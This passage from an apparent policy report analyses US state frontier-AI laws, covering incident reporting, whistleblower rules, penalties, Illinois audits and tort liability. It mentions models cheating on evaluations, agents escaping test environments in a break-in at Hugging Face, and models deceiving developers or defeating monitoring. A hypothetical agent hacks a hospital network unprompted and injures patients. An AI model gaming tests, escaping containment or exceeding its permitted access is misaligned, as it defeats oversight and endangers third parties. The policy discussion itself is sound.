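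The Hugging Face break-in is the only one of these cases with a good argument for mandatory reporting, and the responsible agency rejected it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A much wider definition could swamp a small state office. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt would produce a steady stream of trivial filings. To avoid this, Arnold and Llerena would make unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures reportable, but with slower or periodic deadlines for all but the most severe events. This seems workable as long as a report remains a few sentences long. Their objection to the deception category is also hard to answer. The present laws require a report only if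 a model deceived its developer and this increases the risk of catastrophe, but often only an investigation can establish either. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* likewise lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

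### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

All three laws also require large developers to provide periodic summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, whether or not an incident has occurred. In California, a developer can replace the usual three-month interval with another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but New York's office must agree to the change.

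These summaries are the main way a state can learn about models that nobody outside the company can use yet. One of the models in the Hugging Face case was unreleased. If OpenAI had assessed in May whether its experimental agents could escape their test environment, the result would arguably have belonged in its next summary, two months before the break-in.

The duty to summarise "any" assessment leaves a gap, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously unless the law also sets a minimum. The framework limits this to some extent, since it must describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use. A developer that promises a quarterly assessment in its framework breaks the law if it makes none.

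California restricts access to the summaries to staff with a "specific need to know", and public records laws do not apply to them. New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. The California and Illinois provisions on passing information to the federal government mention incident reports but not these summaries. If a California summary revealed that a model could defeat its developer's monitoring, the state would have no express power under the act to send the summary to federal security officials. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because they expect information relevant to national security to come from internal models.

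### Who can report a danger from inside

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes a tester on a biosecurity team but not an engineer who builds the billing system and happens to see an alarming message. The definition does not mention contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

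Covered employees may disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that it shows a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because conduct can be dangerous without breaking any rule, as the reporting gap shows. Everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. The billing engineer could therefore safely tell the authorities that the company had ignored its framework, but might have no protection for reporting a danger that the framework allows.

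Protection also depends on who receives the information. California's list of recipients includes the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It omits journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. Illinois includes its emergency agency.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a disclosure with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

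California gives whistleblowers fairly strong procedural protections. If a company fires a safety tester after she writes to the attorney general, she has to show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

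*California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Regulatory Oversight, describes whistleblowers' relief as limited to injunctions and attorney's fees. The law's whistleblower section does not mention damages for lost pay, but its remedies are in addition to those under other state laws, so a dismissed employee may be able to claim damages under those laws.

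Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not the rules on proof and temporary relief, leaving employees to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's amended law has no whistleblower section.

### The expected penalty and the cost of delay

The million-dollar civil penalties apply to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited misleading statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. Illinois also penalizes failure to have an audit. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, even for repeat violations, while New York and Illinois raise the cap to $3 million for each violation after the first. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The New York and Illinois agencies can, however, impose a separate penalty of $1,000 a day on a large developer that operates in the state without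 filing a basic disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts.

A company that cares only about money would compare the cost of compliance with the expected penalty, which is the amount of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the attorney general finds out, sues and wins. Suppose a company promised in its framework to run a test that would delay a release by two weeks, and it puts the chance of being penalized for skipping the test at 25%. The expected penalty for a first violation is at most 0.25 × $1 million, or $250,000.

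The smallest company that counts as large has annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.37 million a day. If a new model would add a tenth to that revenue, each day of delay costs about $137,000, and a two-week delay costs $1.9 million. Skipping the test would save money even if the company were certain to face the maximum penalty for one violation. If the chance of a penalty were 25%, the attorney general would have to prove about eight separate violations for the expected penalty to match the cost of the delay, and the acts do not say how to count violations. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the same delay would cost $77 million, and the California maximum would equal the cost of less than five hours of delay.

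The 25% and the tenth are guesses, and a company may recover some of the delayed sales later, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. The penalties are probably large enough to make companies file documents, which is cheap, but they give companies very little reason to hold back a profitable model.

The usual reply is that companies fear other consequences more than the penalty. A bank that buys access to a model can require the developer to follow its framework and cancel the contract if it doesn't. Investigations take up executives' time and expose internal messages. Some evidence supports this view. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its upcoming Astra model until stronger security controls were in place, though no regulator had fined the company. The pause came within weeks of a very public embarrassment, although OpenAI's voluntary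 policy also called for a halt at the highest risk level.

These pressures work only if outsiders know what happened. KQED observed in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and that nobody in government could tell how often others had failed to disclose theirs. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that do not. If they are right, openness can hurt a company's reputation, and the narrow reporting duty makes it easier to stay silent.

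### Enforcement up to December 2026

No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been preparing for enforcement. In February he said he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). At the time, though, he was investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images, not catastrophic risk.

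The Hugging Face case led to the first major action against a developer over this kind of risk. Attorney General Bonta had announced a formal investigation by early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, while continuing to monitor the industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Reports of a widening Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers appeared around the same time (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

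The title page of Bonta's mid-November complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, but not SB 53. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of stonewalling state investigations. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it tested its models under strict control.

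A false assurance of that kind might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. But under SB 53 the attorney general could seek at most $1 million per violation, and he would have no express power to seek an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. Under the older statutes he is asking for civil penalties, an injunction, and abatement, which is an order to remove the danger.

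## Independent audits

Under California's SB 53, officials depend mostly on a developer's own account of whether it follows its framework. From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require every large frontier developer to have an independent auditor check this each year and to publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

### An Illinois audit from start to finish

The Illinois General Assembly passed the audit clause unchanged from a May 2026 Senate amendment. It dropped some of the amendment's other wording, including the rule that freed an original developer from responsibility for a model someone else had modified.

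A company that becomes large after the start date gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. If a developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it counts as large from 1 January 2029 and must start hiring auditors in April. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hires an auditor in December 2028 has apparently met its duty for that year, even if the public doesn't see the report until well into 2029.

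A hypothetical developer makes two promises in its safety framework. Before every release, staff from outside the training team will repeat the tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, and the head of safety will sign the results.

The developer must first find an auditor with "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A specialist testing company could qualify, and so could an accounting firm that has brought in such experts before. The auditor needs neither a licence nor approval from a state office. Senate Republican leader John Curran complained in committee on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Amendments a week later clarified who qualifies, excluding people without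 relevant experience. The developer still judges whether an auditor is competent, and the attorney general can dispute that judgement only afterwards.

The developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay for the work, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The developer therefore cannot hire a testing company in which it owns shares, or offer a bonus for a clean report. The act does not define "financial interest". If a court takes it to mean something like a shareholding or a loan, an auditor could still sell the developer consulting services, audit tests it had helped to design, or keep the same client for twenty years.

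Once hired, the auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The imaginary developer would have to hand over its test logs, signed results and release dates. METR and Redwood Research had no such right when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in on terms that OpenAI set. But the clause on materials does not mention interviewing staff or running the model, so an auditor may have to negotiate for both.

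The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality.

The auditor then writes a report that contains:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for better compliance;
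- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out its duties and given them real power;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have;
- the methods of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor, who certifies the results.

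Suppose the imaginary developer released four models during the year. The head of safety signed the test results for three of them before release. The fourth was released on 9 May, but the signature was dated 12 May. The auditor has to decide whether this deviation is material and, if so, explain it in the report. It might recommend a system that blocks each release until the head of safety has signed. It could still conclude that the developer had substantially complied, because the act sets no limit on the number of late signatures.

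The developer must publish the audit report, with a high-level summary, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as for its other documents, and sends only the redacted version to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, because the act exempts any in the state's possession from public records requests. But the act gives officials no express right to demand one, so the attorney general would presumably need a subpoena.

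A developer that does not get an audit faces the act's usual civil penalty. There is no penalty for an audit finding alone, and the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But breaking its own framework is a separate violation, and the attorney general may use the report to find such violations. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and that their findings may be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises considering legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, before the first audit begins. The act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

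The audit covers only the duties in one section of the act, which include the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reports and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so an auditor need not check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident. Oddly, Illinois accepts a substitute federal standard only if it requires audits that cover incident reporting.

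### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An audit can test whether a developer followed its framework, whether the framework is good enough, or whether a particular model is safe. Each test requires different evidence, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a company's framework commits it to asking each new model 200 questions about making pathogens, and to adding safeguards if the model answers more than 20 correctly. To test compliance, an auditor would check the logs to see whether the company asked all 200 questions and added the safeguards when the score required them. An accountant with some technical help could do this. To test adequacy, the auditor would have to decide whether 20 is a sensible limit and whether the questions cover the steps where real attackers get stuck. That takes a biologist, and two good biologists might disagree. To test the model's safety,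 someone would have to try to get dangerous help from it, perhaps for weeks and with every known trick for defeating safeguards.

A model that scores 19 passes the compliance test. But if all the questions came from an undergraduate textbook, the framework is inadequate, and the model could be very dangerous even though the company kept all its promises.

SB 315 requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this requirement "relatively modest" because the auditor does not evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The law firm Akerman likewise says the auditor decides whether developers follow their stated protocols, and that the act leaves the public and others to judge the worth of those protocols. Cooley's advice to clients describes AI audits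 more broadly, as verifying the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards, but the act does not require auditors to do this.

In two areas, though, the auditor has to check more than whether the company's records match its commitments. The assessment of internal controls covers the "empowerment" of senior staff. An auditor who finds that the head of safety has signed every form but has never been able to delay a release should report it, even if the framework doesn't address the point. The audit also covers the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a transparency report calls a model's biological risk low and the company's internal tests suggest otherwise, an auditor with access to both has found a possible violation. The auditor can make that comparison without running its own tests, whereas the public sees only the published summary.

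An audit of this kind would have helped with the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's disputed table required safeguards against misalignment, which would have given the public a reading of the text from someone other than OpenAI and its critics. But that reading might have come a year after the release. The framework OpenAI later published for SB 53 leaves out the requirement, so an auditor checking that document would not have to decide this question.

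The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says vague commitments "cannot be meaningfully audited", citing a promise that a company "may also solicit external expert input". A company could keep that promise without consulting anyone. Audits could even give companies more reason to write vaguely, because they make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with compliance. Experts disagree about how to measure a model's safety, and without an agreed measure, an auditor would be substituting its own opinion for the company's. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts this starting point for Illinois but wants other states to set substantive standards for frameworks. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that audits and testing are "foundational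 safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability". He worried that modest standards could become permanent.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about people who assess AI systems. SB 813 creates an official designation for expert assessors, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors and sets rules for their work. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor or auditor.

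| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year, if they are large | No | No |
| What it does for auditors | Requires competence and limits financial ties | Offers a state designation to those with proven expertise | Requires registration and sets rules of conduct |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the developer's duties | Risks posed by an AI system or model | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
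| Main date | 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

SB 813 calls its designated assessors "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how they apply, which criteria they must meet and when they lose the designation. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its ability to assess a model's risks and its independence from the companies it assesses. Applicants must also propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each designated organisation submits a yearly report on its standards, its methods and any changes in its funding.

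SB 813 therefore concerns the safety of models, which the Illinois audit does not cover, but it makes assessment voluntary. It expressly lets developers operate in California without engaging one of these organisations or undergoing an audit. A developer might still want an audit for its customers or insurer. It could also cite the audit in court, where an audit that follows the state's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that AI caused harm. An early version of the bill would have gone further by presuming that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

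AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering. The act, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is much more detailed than SB 315 about independence. A registered auditor must refuse a job if it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not evaluate its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. It must describe the limits of each audit, including any gaps in its access, and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

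An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final act bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

Registration is also limited evidence of an auditor's competence, because applicants list their standards, certifications and procedures but do not sit an exam. The state's website must say that registration is not an endorsement. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the independence and reporting requirements, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. The large accounting firms will therefore find it fairly easy to enter this market.

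AB 1405 does not make it entirely clear whether a San Francisco firm that audits a developer under Illinois law must register in California. It refers to compliance with "state law" without specifying the state, though applicants must list the California laws under which they conduct audits. It also says that it does not impede audits that another statute required before its own rules took effect, which would probably cover the Illinois audits.

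Supporters see the two California laws as preparation for compulsory audits. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder, backed them as complementary. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". The timing is awkward, though, because Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day by which California must finish its criteria for assessors, and a year before California's register opens.

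### Are there enough standards and auditors?

Trade groups opposed the audit clause in Illinois mainly because they thought nobody could carry out the audits. Amy Bos of NetChoice, which represents internet companies, asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill or strike the clause. Bos (2026) argued in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that developers would have to find auditors who do not exist for "undefined audits against non-existent standards" and would face a penalty if they failed. The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Bos said that none exist for the safety of frontier models.

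Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected in committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Consumer Technology Association wrote that there were too few qualified auditors. Chamber of Progress opposed the audit requirement as premature. The group's partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

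The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked Illinois to study independent audits first, as Virginia has decided to do, and only then consider making them compulsory. The study would examine whether credible auditors exist, which standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they need a licence.

Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that lawmakers had looked into this and found a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms able to do the work. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reported that the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the clause, named the same two groups. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the objection is weak, because everyone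 has a year and a half between signature and the first audits to prepare, and because a legal requirement will create demand for auditors and methods.

The trade groups' argument would be strong against a compulsory audit of model safety, but it is much weaker against a compliance audit. Accountants already have professional standards for checking a company's claims against its records, such as the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which California's AB 1405 refers to. The act and the company's own framework set out the standards the company has to meet, so an auditor can identify a violation, such as a late signature, without an agreed theory of AI safety.

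The objections identify a real gap. Two competent auditors could examine different numbers of records and set different thresholds for a material deviation, which would make their reports hard to compare. CCIA's four questions are good, but a few rounds of audits would settle them better than a study would. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the Illinois emergency agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. That would help, and the agency could do it before 2028. Developers may also get some practice before then, because several have agreed to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House.

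Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, also objected to the cost, calling audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. The duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups will never need an audit. Kudon argued that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, but a $2 million audit would cost the smallest covered company only 0.4% of its annual revenue. Bos warned that developers would move to friendlier states, but the audit duty does not depend on where a company trains its models.

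OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the bill. OpenAI praised its "clear expectations around safety, transparency, incident reporting, and accountability", and Anthropic said that "enforceable accountability" mattered more as models grew more powerful. Both companies would face audits, and Didech took their support as a sign that they could comply. This support is fair evidence that the duty is workable, but weak evidence that it is demanding, because each company would be audited against a framework it wrote. The law also imposes the same cost on their competitors.

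Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state emergency agency were among those that asked for changes to the bill. The resulting amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications and the contents of the report. They also added the security protocols, which address the concern that auditors would leak secrets. That concern is serious when the documents may describe how a model helped with a pathogen. A developer can keep such documents in a locked room and let the auditor read them there.

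If this protection prevents an auditor from keeping notes or copies, the auditor may be unable to show later why it signed the report, and nobody else can easily repeat its work. California, by contrast, requires documents to be kept for ten years. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to store the auditor's notes under seal, where the attorney general could subpoena them. SB 315 allows this but does not require it.

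### When the audited company chooses the auditor

A more serious weakness, which neither NetChoice's letter nor CCIA's mentions, is that the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. SB 315 forbids a fee that depends on the findings, but an auditor knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The market is also small, with five to eight developers if Brookings' estimate for California holds for Illinois. A specialist firm with four developers as clients, each paying the same fee, would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

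The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants. Gujarat already required these plants to have a private firm audit their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

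The new system changed several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of from the plant. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors started from the result the client needed. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ), and the dirtiest plants made the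 largest cuts.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false readings. The conflict of interest in Gujarat did not require a contract that tied the fee to the reading, because a plant that disliked its auditor could hire another. Illinois's SB 315 bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but it still lets developers replace an auditor they dislike.

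A frontier developer's auditors should be wrong less often than Gujarat's pollution auditors. Audits in Gujarat were cheap, and the firms that sold them had little reputation to protect. An international accounting firm that signed a false report would risk far more than one client's fee. The plants in Gujarat also had more to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator could shut them down, while SB 315's fines are small for a frontier developer. A bad report might still frighten the developer's customers and investors, so the auditor would still face some pressure.

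The trial's remedy is harder to apply to AI developers than its warning. Engineers could measure the same chimney again and compare their reading with the auditor's. In a compliance audit of an AI developer, a second auditor could recheck a sample of the same records, if the developer had kept them, but a judgement about adequacy gives no comparable number to check. Random assignment is also less useful with six developers and perhaps five auditors than with hundreds of plants, although a state could choose the auditor itself, as California's AB 1 proposes. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and whether their work was rechecked all at the same time, so the trial cannot show how much any one change would achieve alone.

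New York City's rules on hiring software show another way an audit law can fail. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that requires an independent bias audit every year for automated tools that employers use to select candidates. Employers must also publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates between groups, so if a tool picks 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.5. Employers have to publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum.

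Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law and how many were outside it, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does.

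Illinois should do better than this at getting audits done. It has only a handful of well-known companies to watch, and its penalties are far larger than the city's. Its emergency agency will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which anyone can compare with the audit reports on the companies' websites. But each developer still decides whether it has trained a frontier model, using figures that outsiders cannot check. A company that puts its largest training run at 9 × 10^25 operations does not need an audit under the Illinois law, so no auditor will see the logs that might show the figure is wrong.

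## Suing a developer under existing law

People injured by an AI model can sue its developer under tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. These mostly judge-made rules differ from state to state, and nearly all of them predate frontier models. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, analyses how tort law applies to developers whose models "inflict, or are used to inflict, large-scale harm".

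In a hypothetical accident, a billing company in Fresno, California, tells an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent cannot find some records it needs, so it breaks into a hospital group's network, although nobody asked it to. Its commands shut down ventilators and drug pumps, seriously injuring 60 patients. The attack also ruins $1.2 billion worth of equipment and erases $800 million worth of data. The agent's developer had promised in its published safety framework to test every new model for unprompted attacks on outside systems, but it skipped the test for this model to meet a launch date.

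The developer violated California's SB 53 when it skipped the test. But the maximum penalty is one two-thousandth of the property damage, and none of it would go to the patients. To recover anything, they would need their own claim, most likely for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and by doing so caused damage the law compensates. The standard of proof is "more likely than not".

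### Duty and breach

Duty is the easiest element for the patients to prove in California. The state's civil code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill", and courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons. A company that releases software able to break into hospitals is in much the same position as a driver, who owes care to pedestrians she has never met. The developer would answer that it had never dealt with the patients and that people generally have no duty to protect strangers, but that principle applies to dangers someone else created.

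To prove breach, the patients must show that a reasonably careful developer would have acted differently. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the skipped test would have cost $2 million and the chance of an accident on this scale was 1 in 500. The expected property damage was then $4 million. If the test would have prevented the accident three times out of four, it would have reduced that expected damage by $3 million. This is more than the test would have cost, so skipping it was careless even without counting the injuries.

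The developer would dispute all of these numbers. It would also point to the tests it did run and, if its rivals don't run the missing test either, argue that it followed industry practice. Courts take industry practice seriously but don't treat it as decisive. In a 1932 case, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. A federal appeals court found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug owners did not supply them.

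The published framework helps the patients because courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own safety rules. The jury can treat this as evidence of what reasonable care required, though a broken rule does not prove negligence by itself. The developer would argue that it had promised more than reasonable care demands. A jury might accept this if the test was an experimental extra, but the argument is weak if the developer skipped a basic check on whether an agent attacks other people's computers. A developer that had followed its framework could cite it in its defence as evidence of a careful process.

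### Would the test have made a difference?

Causation is probably the hardest element. The agent plainly caused the injuries, but the patients must connect their injuries to the developer's carelessness by showing that the test would have exposed the behaviour and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back. Suppose the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the test would have caught the problem and an 80% chance that the developer would then have acted on the result. The chance that testing would have prevented the accident is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so the patients lose on this point even though each step was more likely than not.

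A detailed framework can strengthen the weaker parts of the patients' case. If the developer had committed to withhold any model that failed the test, it would struggle to convince a jury that it would have released this one anyway. The patients can also allege other failings, such as poor monitoring. If the agent worked inside the hospital's network for nine hours, they could argue that proper monitoring would have stopped it after one.

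The injury must also come from a risk that made the conduct careless. A test for unprompted cyberattacks is meant to prevent accidents like this one. If the developer had instead skipped a test of whether the model would help someone make biological weapons, it would still have broken SB 53, but that violation would be unrelated to the ventilators.

### The customer and other people's crimes

The developer would try to shift blame to the billing company, which may have given the agent too much access or ignored warnings. Their contract may require the billing company to cover the developer's losses, but it does not bind the patients, who never signed it.

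Suppose a jury puts 70% of the fault on the developer, 20% on the billing company and 10% on the hospital group for running outdated software. One patient has lost $3 million in medical costs and earnings and is awarded another $2 million for pain and suffering. In California, each defendant can be liable for the whole financial loss but only for its own share of the pain and suffering. The patient could therefore collect $4.4 million from the developer ($3 million plus 70% of $2 million), and the developer could then seek a contribution from the others. The hospital group's own claim would shrink by 10% to reflect its share of the fault.

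The case could be more complicated if the agent only opened a way into the network, and a ransomware gang found it two days later and shut down the ventilators. The developer would argue that the gang's crime broke the chain of causation. This defence usually fails if the crime was foreseeable, and criminals are very likely to exploit an unsecured hospital network.

The patients' case would be weaker if a criminal had used the model as a tool from the start. Courts are reluctant to hold companies liable for other people's crimes, and New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns. A woman alleges in a federal lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has made a similar argument in response, saying that it could not have known what he planned and had no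 duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even if OpenAI wins on that point, the hospital patients could argue that their case is different because no human chose to attack them.

### Losses that are only financial

Negligence law compensates injured people and the owners of damaged property much more readily than people who only lose money. If the shutdown costs nearby pharmacies and visiting surgeons $300 million in income, they will probably recover nothing. In 2019 California's supreme court rejected such claims by businesses near Aliso Canyon, where a gas leak had driven thousands of residents from their homes. The court feared that liability for losses that spread through a local economy would have no sensible limit.

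The hospital group's claim for its $800 million data loss is less certain. The AI safety statutes define property to include intangible things, but only for deciding what counts as a catastrophe. In a negligence suit, the developer could argue that erased files are a financial loss rather than property damage, and courts have disagreed about this. Frontier models are especially likely to cause this kind of harm, because a cyberattack can cost billions of dollars without damaging anything physical.

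### Evidence in the developer's hands

The developer holds most of the evidence the victims need: test records, safety staff's messages, and logs of what the agent did. They get it through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. The developer can ask the court for a protective order to keep trade secrets confidential, but it usually cannot refuse to hand them over.

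Discovery usually comes after the defendant has had a chance to ask for dismissal, so the patients need enough facts for a credible complaint before they see any internal documents. SB 53 helps them at this point because the framework identifies the test that the developer promised, and the transparency report has to summarise the developer's risk assessments for the model. If that report leaves out the test, the patients' lawyers can make a specific allegation and demand a specific record.

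Plaintiffs can still face a long fight to get the documents. According to Johnson, California's attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI may have an answer to this, but if a state with investigative powers has trouble getting records, 60 injured patients should expect trouble too. A judge can, however, penalise a party that defies a discovery order.

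### Broken promises, false statements and savings clauses

The Illinois General Assembly ruled out a private right of action in SB 315 but preserved victims' existing claims. If the hospital were in Chicago and the accident happened after the framework duty begins in 2028, the patients could not sue the developer for violating SB 315, but they could sue for negligence and offer the violation as evidence.

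That evidence may carry special weight. In Illinois, breaking a law designed to protect life or property can count as evidence of negligence if the injury is of the kind the law was meant to prevent. California presumes negligence in such cases, unless the defendant can justify or excuse the violation. The patients would argue that frontier safety laws exist to prevent catastrophes. The developer would reply that these laws require transparency and leave the precautions to each company, so they contain no standard of care for a court to apply. In Illinois it would add that the patients were in effect claiming a private right of action that the law doesn't give them.

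The patients have the better argument on the Illinois clause, because legislators could have barred courts from considering violations in other lawsuits and did not. It is much less certain whether a developer's duty to follow its own framework sets a standard of care. If courts decide that it does, two developers that skip the same test could face different presumptions because only one had promised to run it.

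The promise could also support a claim for negligent undertaking. A company that takes on a task to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on the promise. The patients never read the framework, but the billing company might have chosen this agent because the developer said it tested for attacks.

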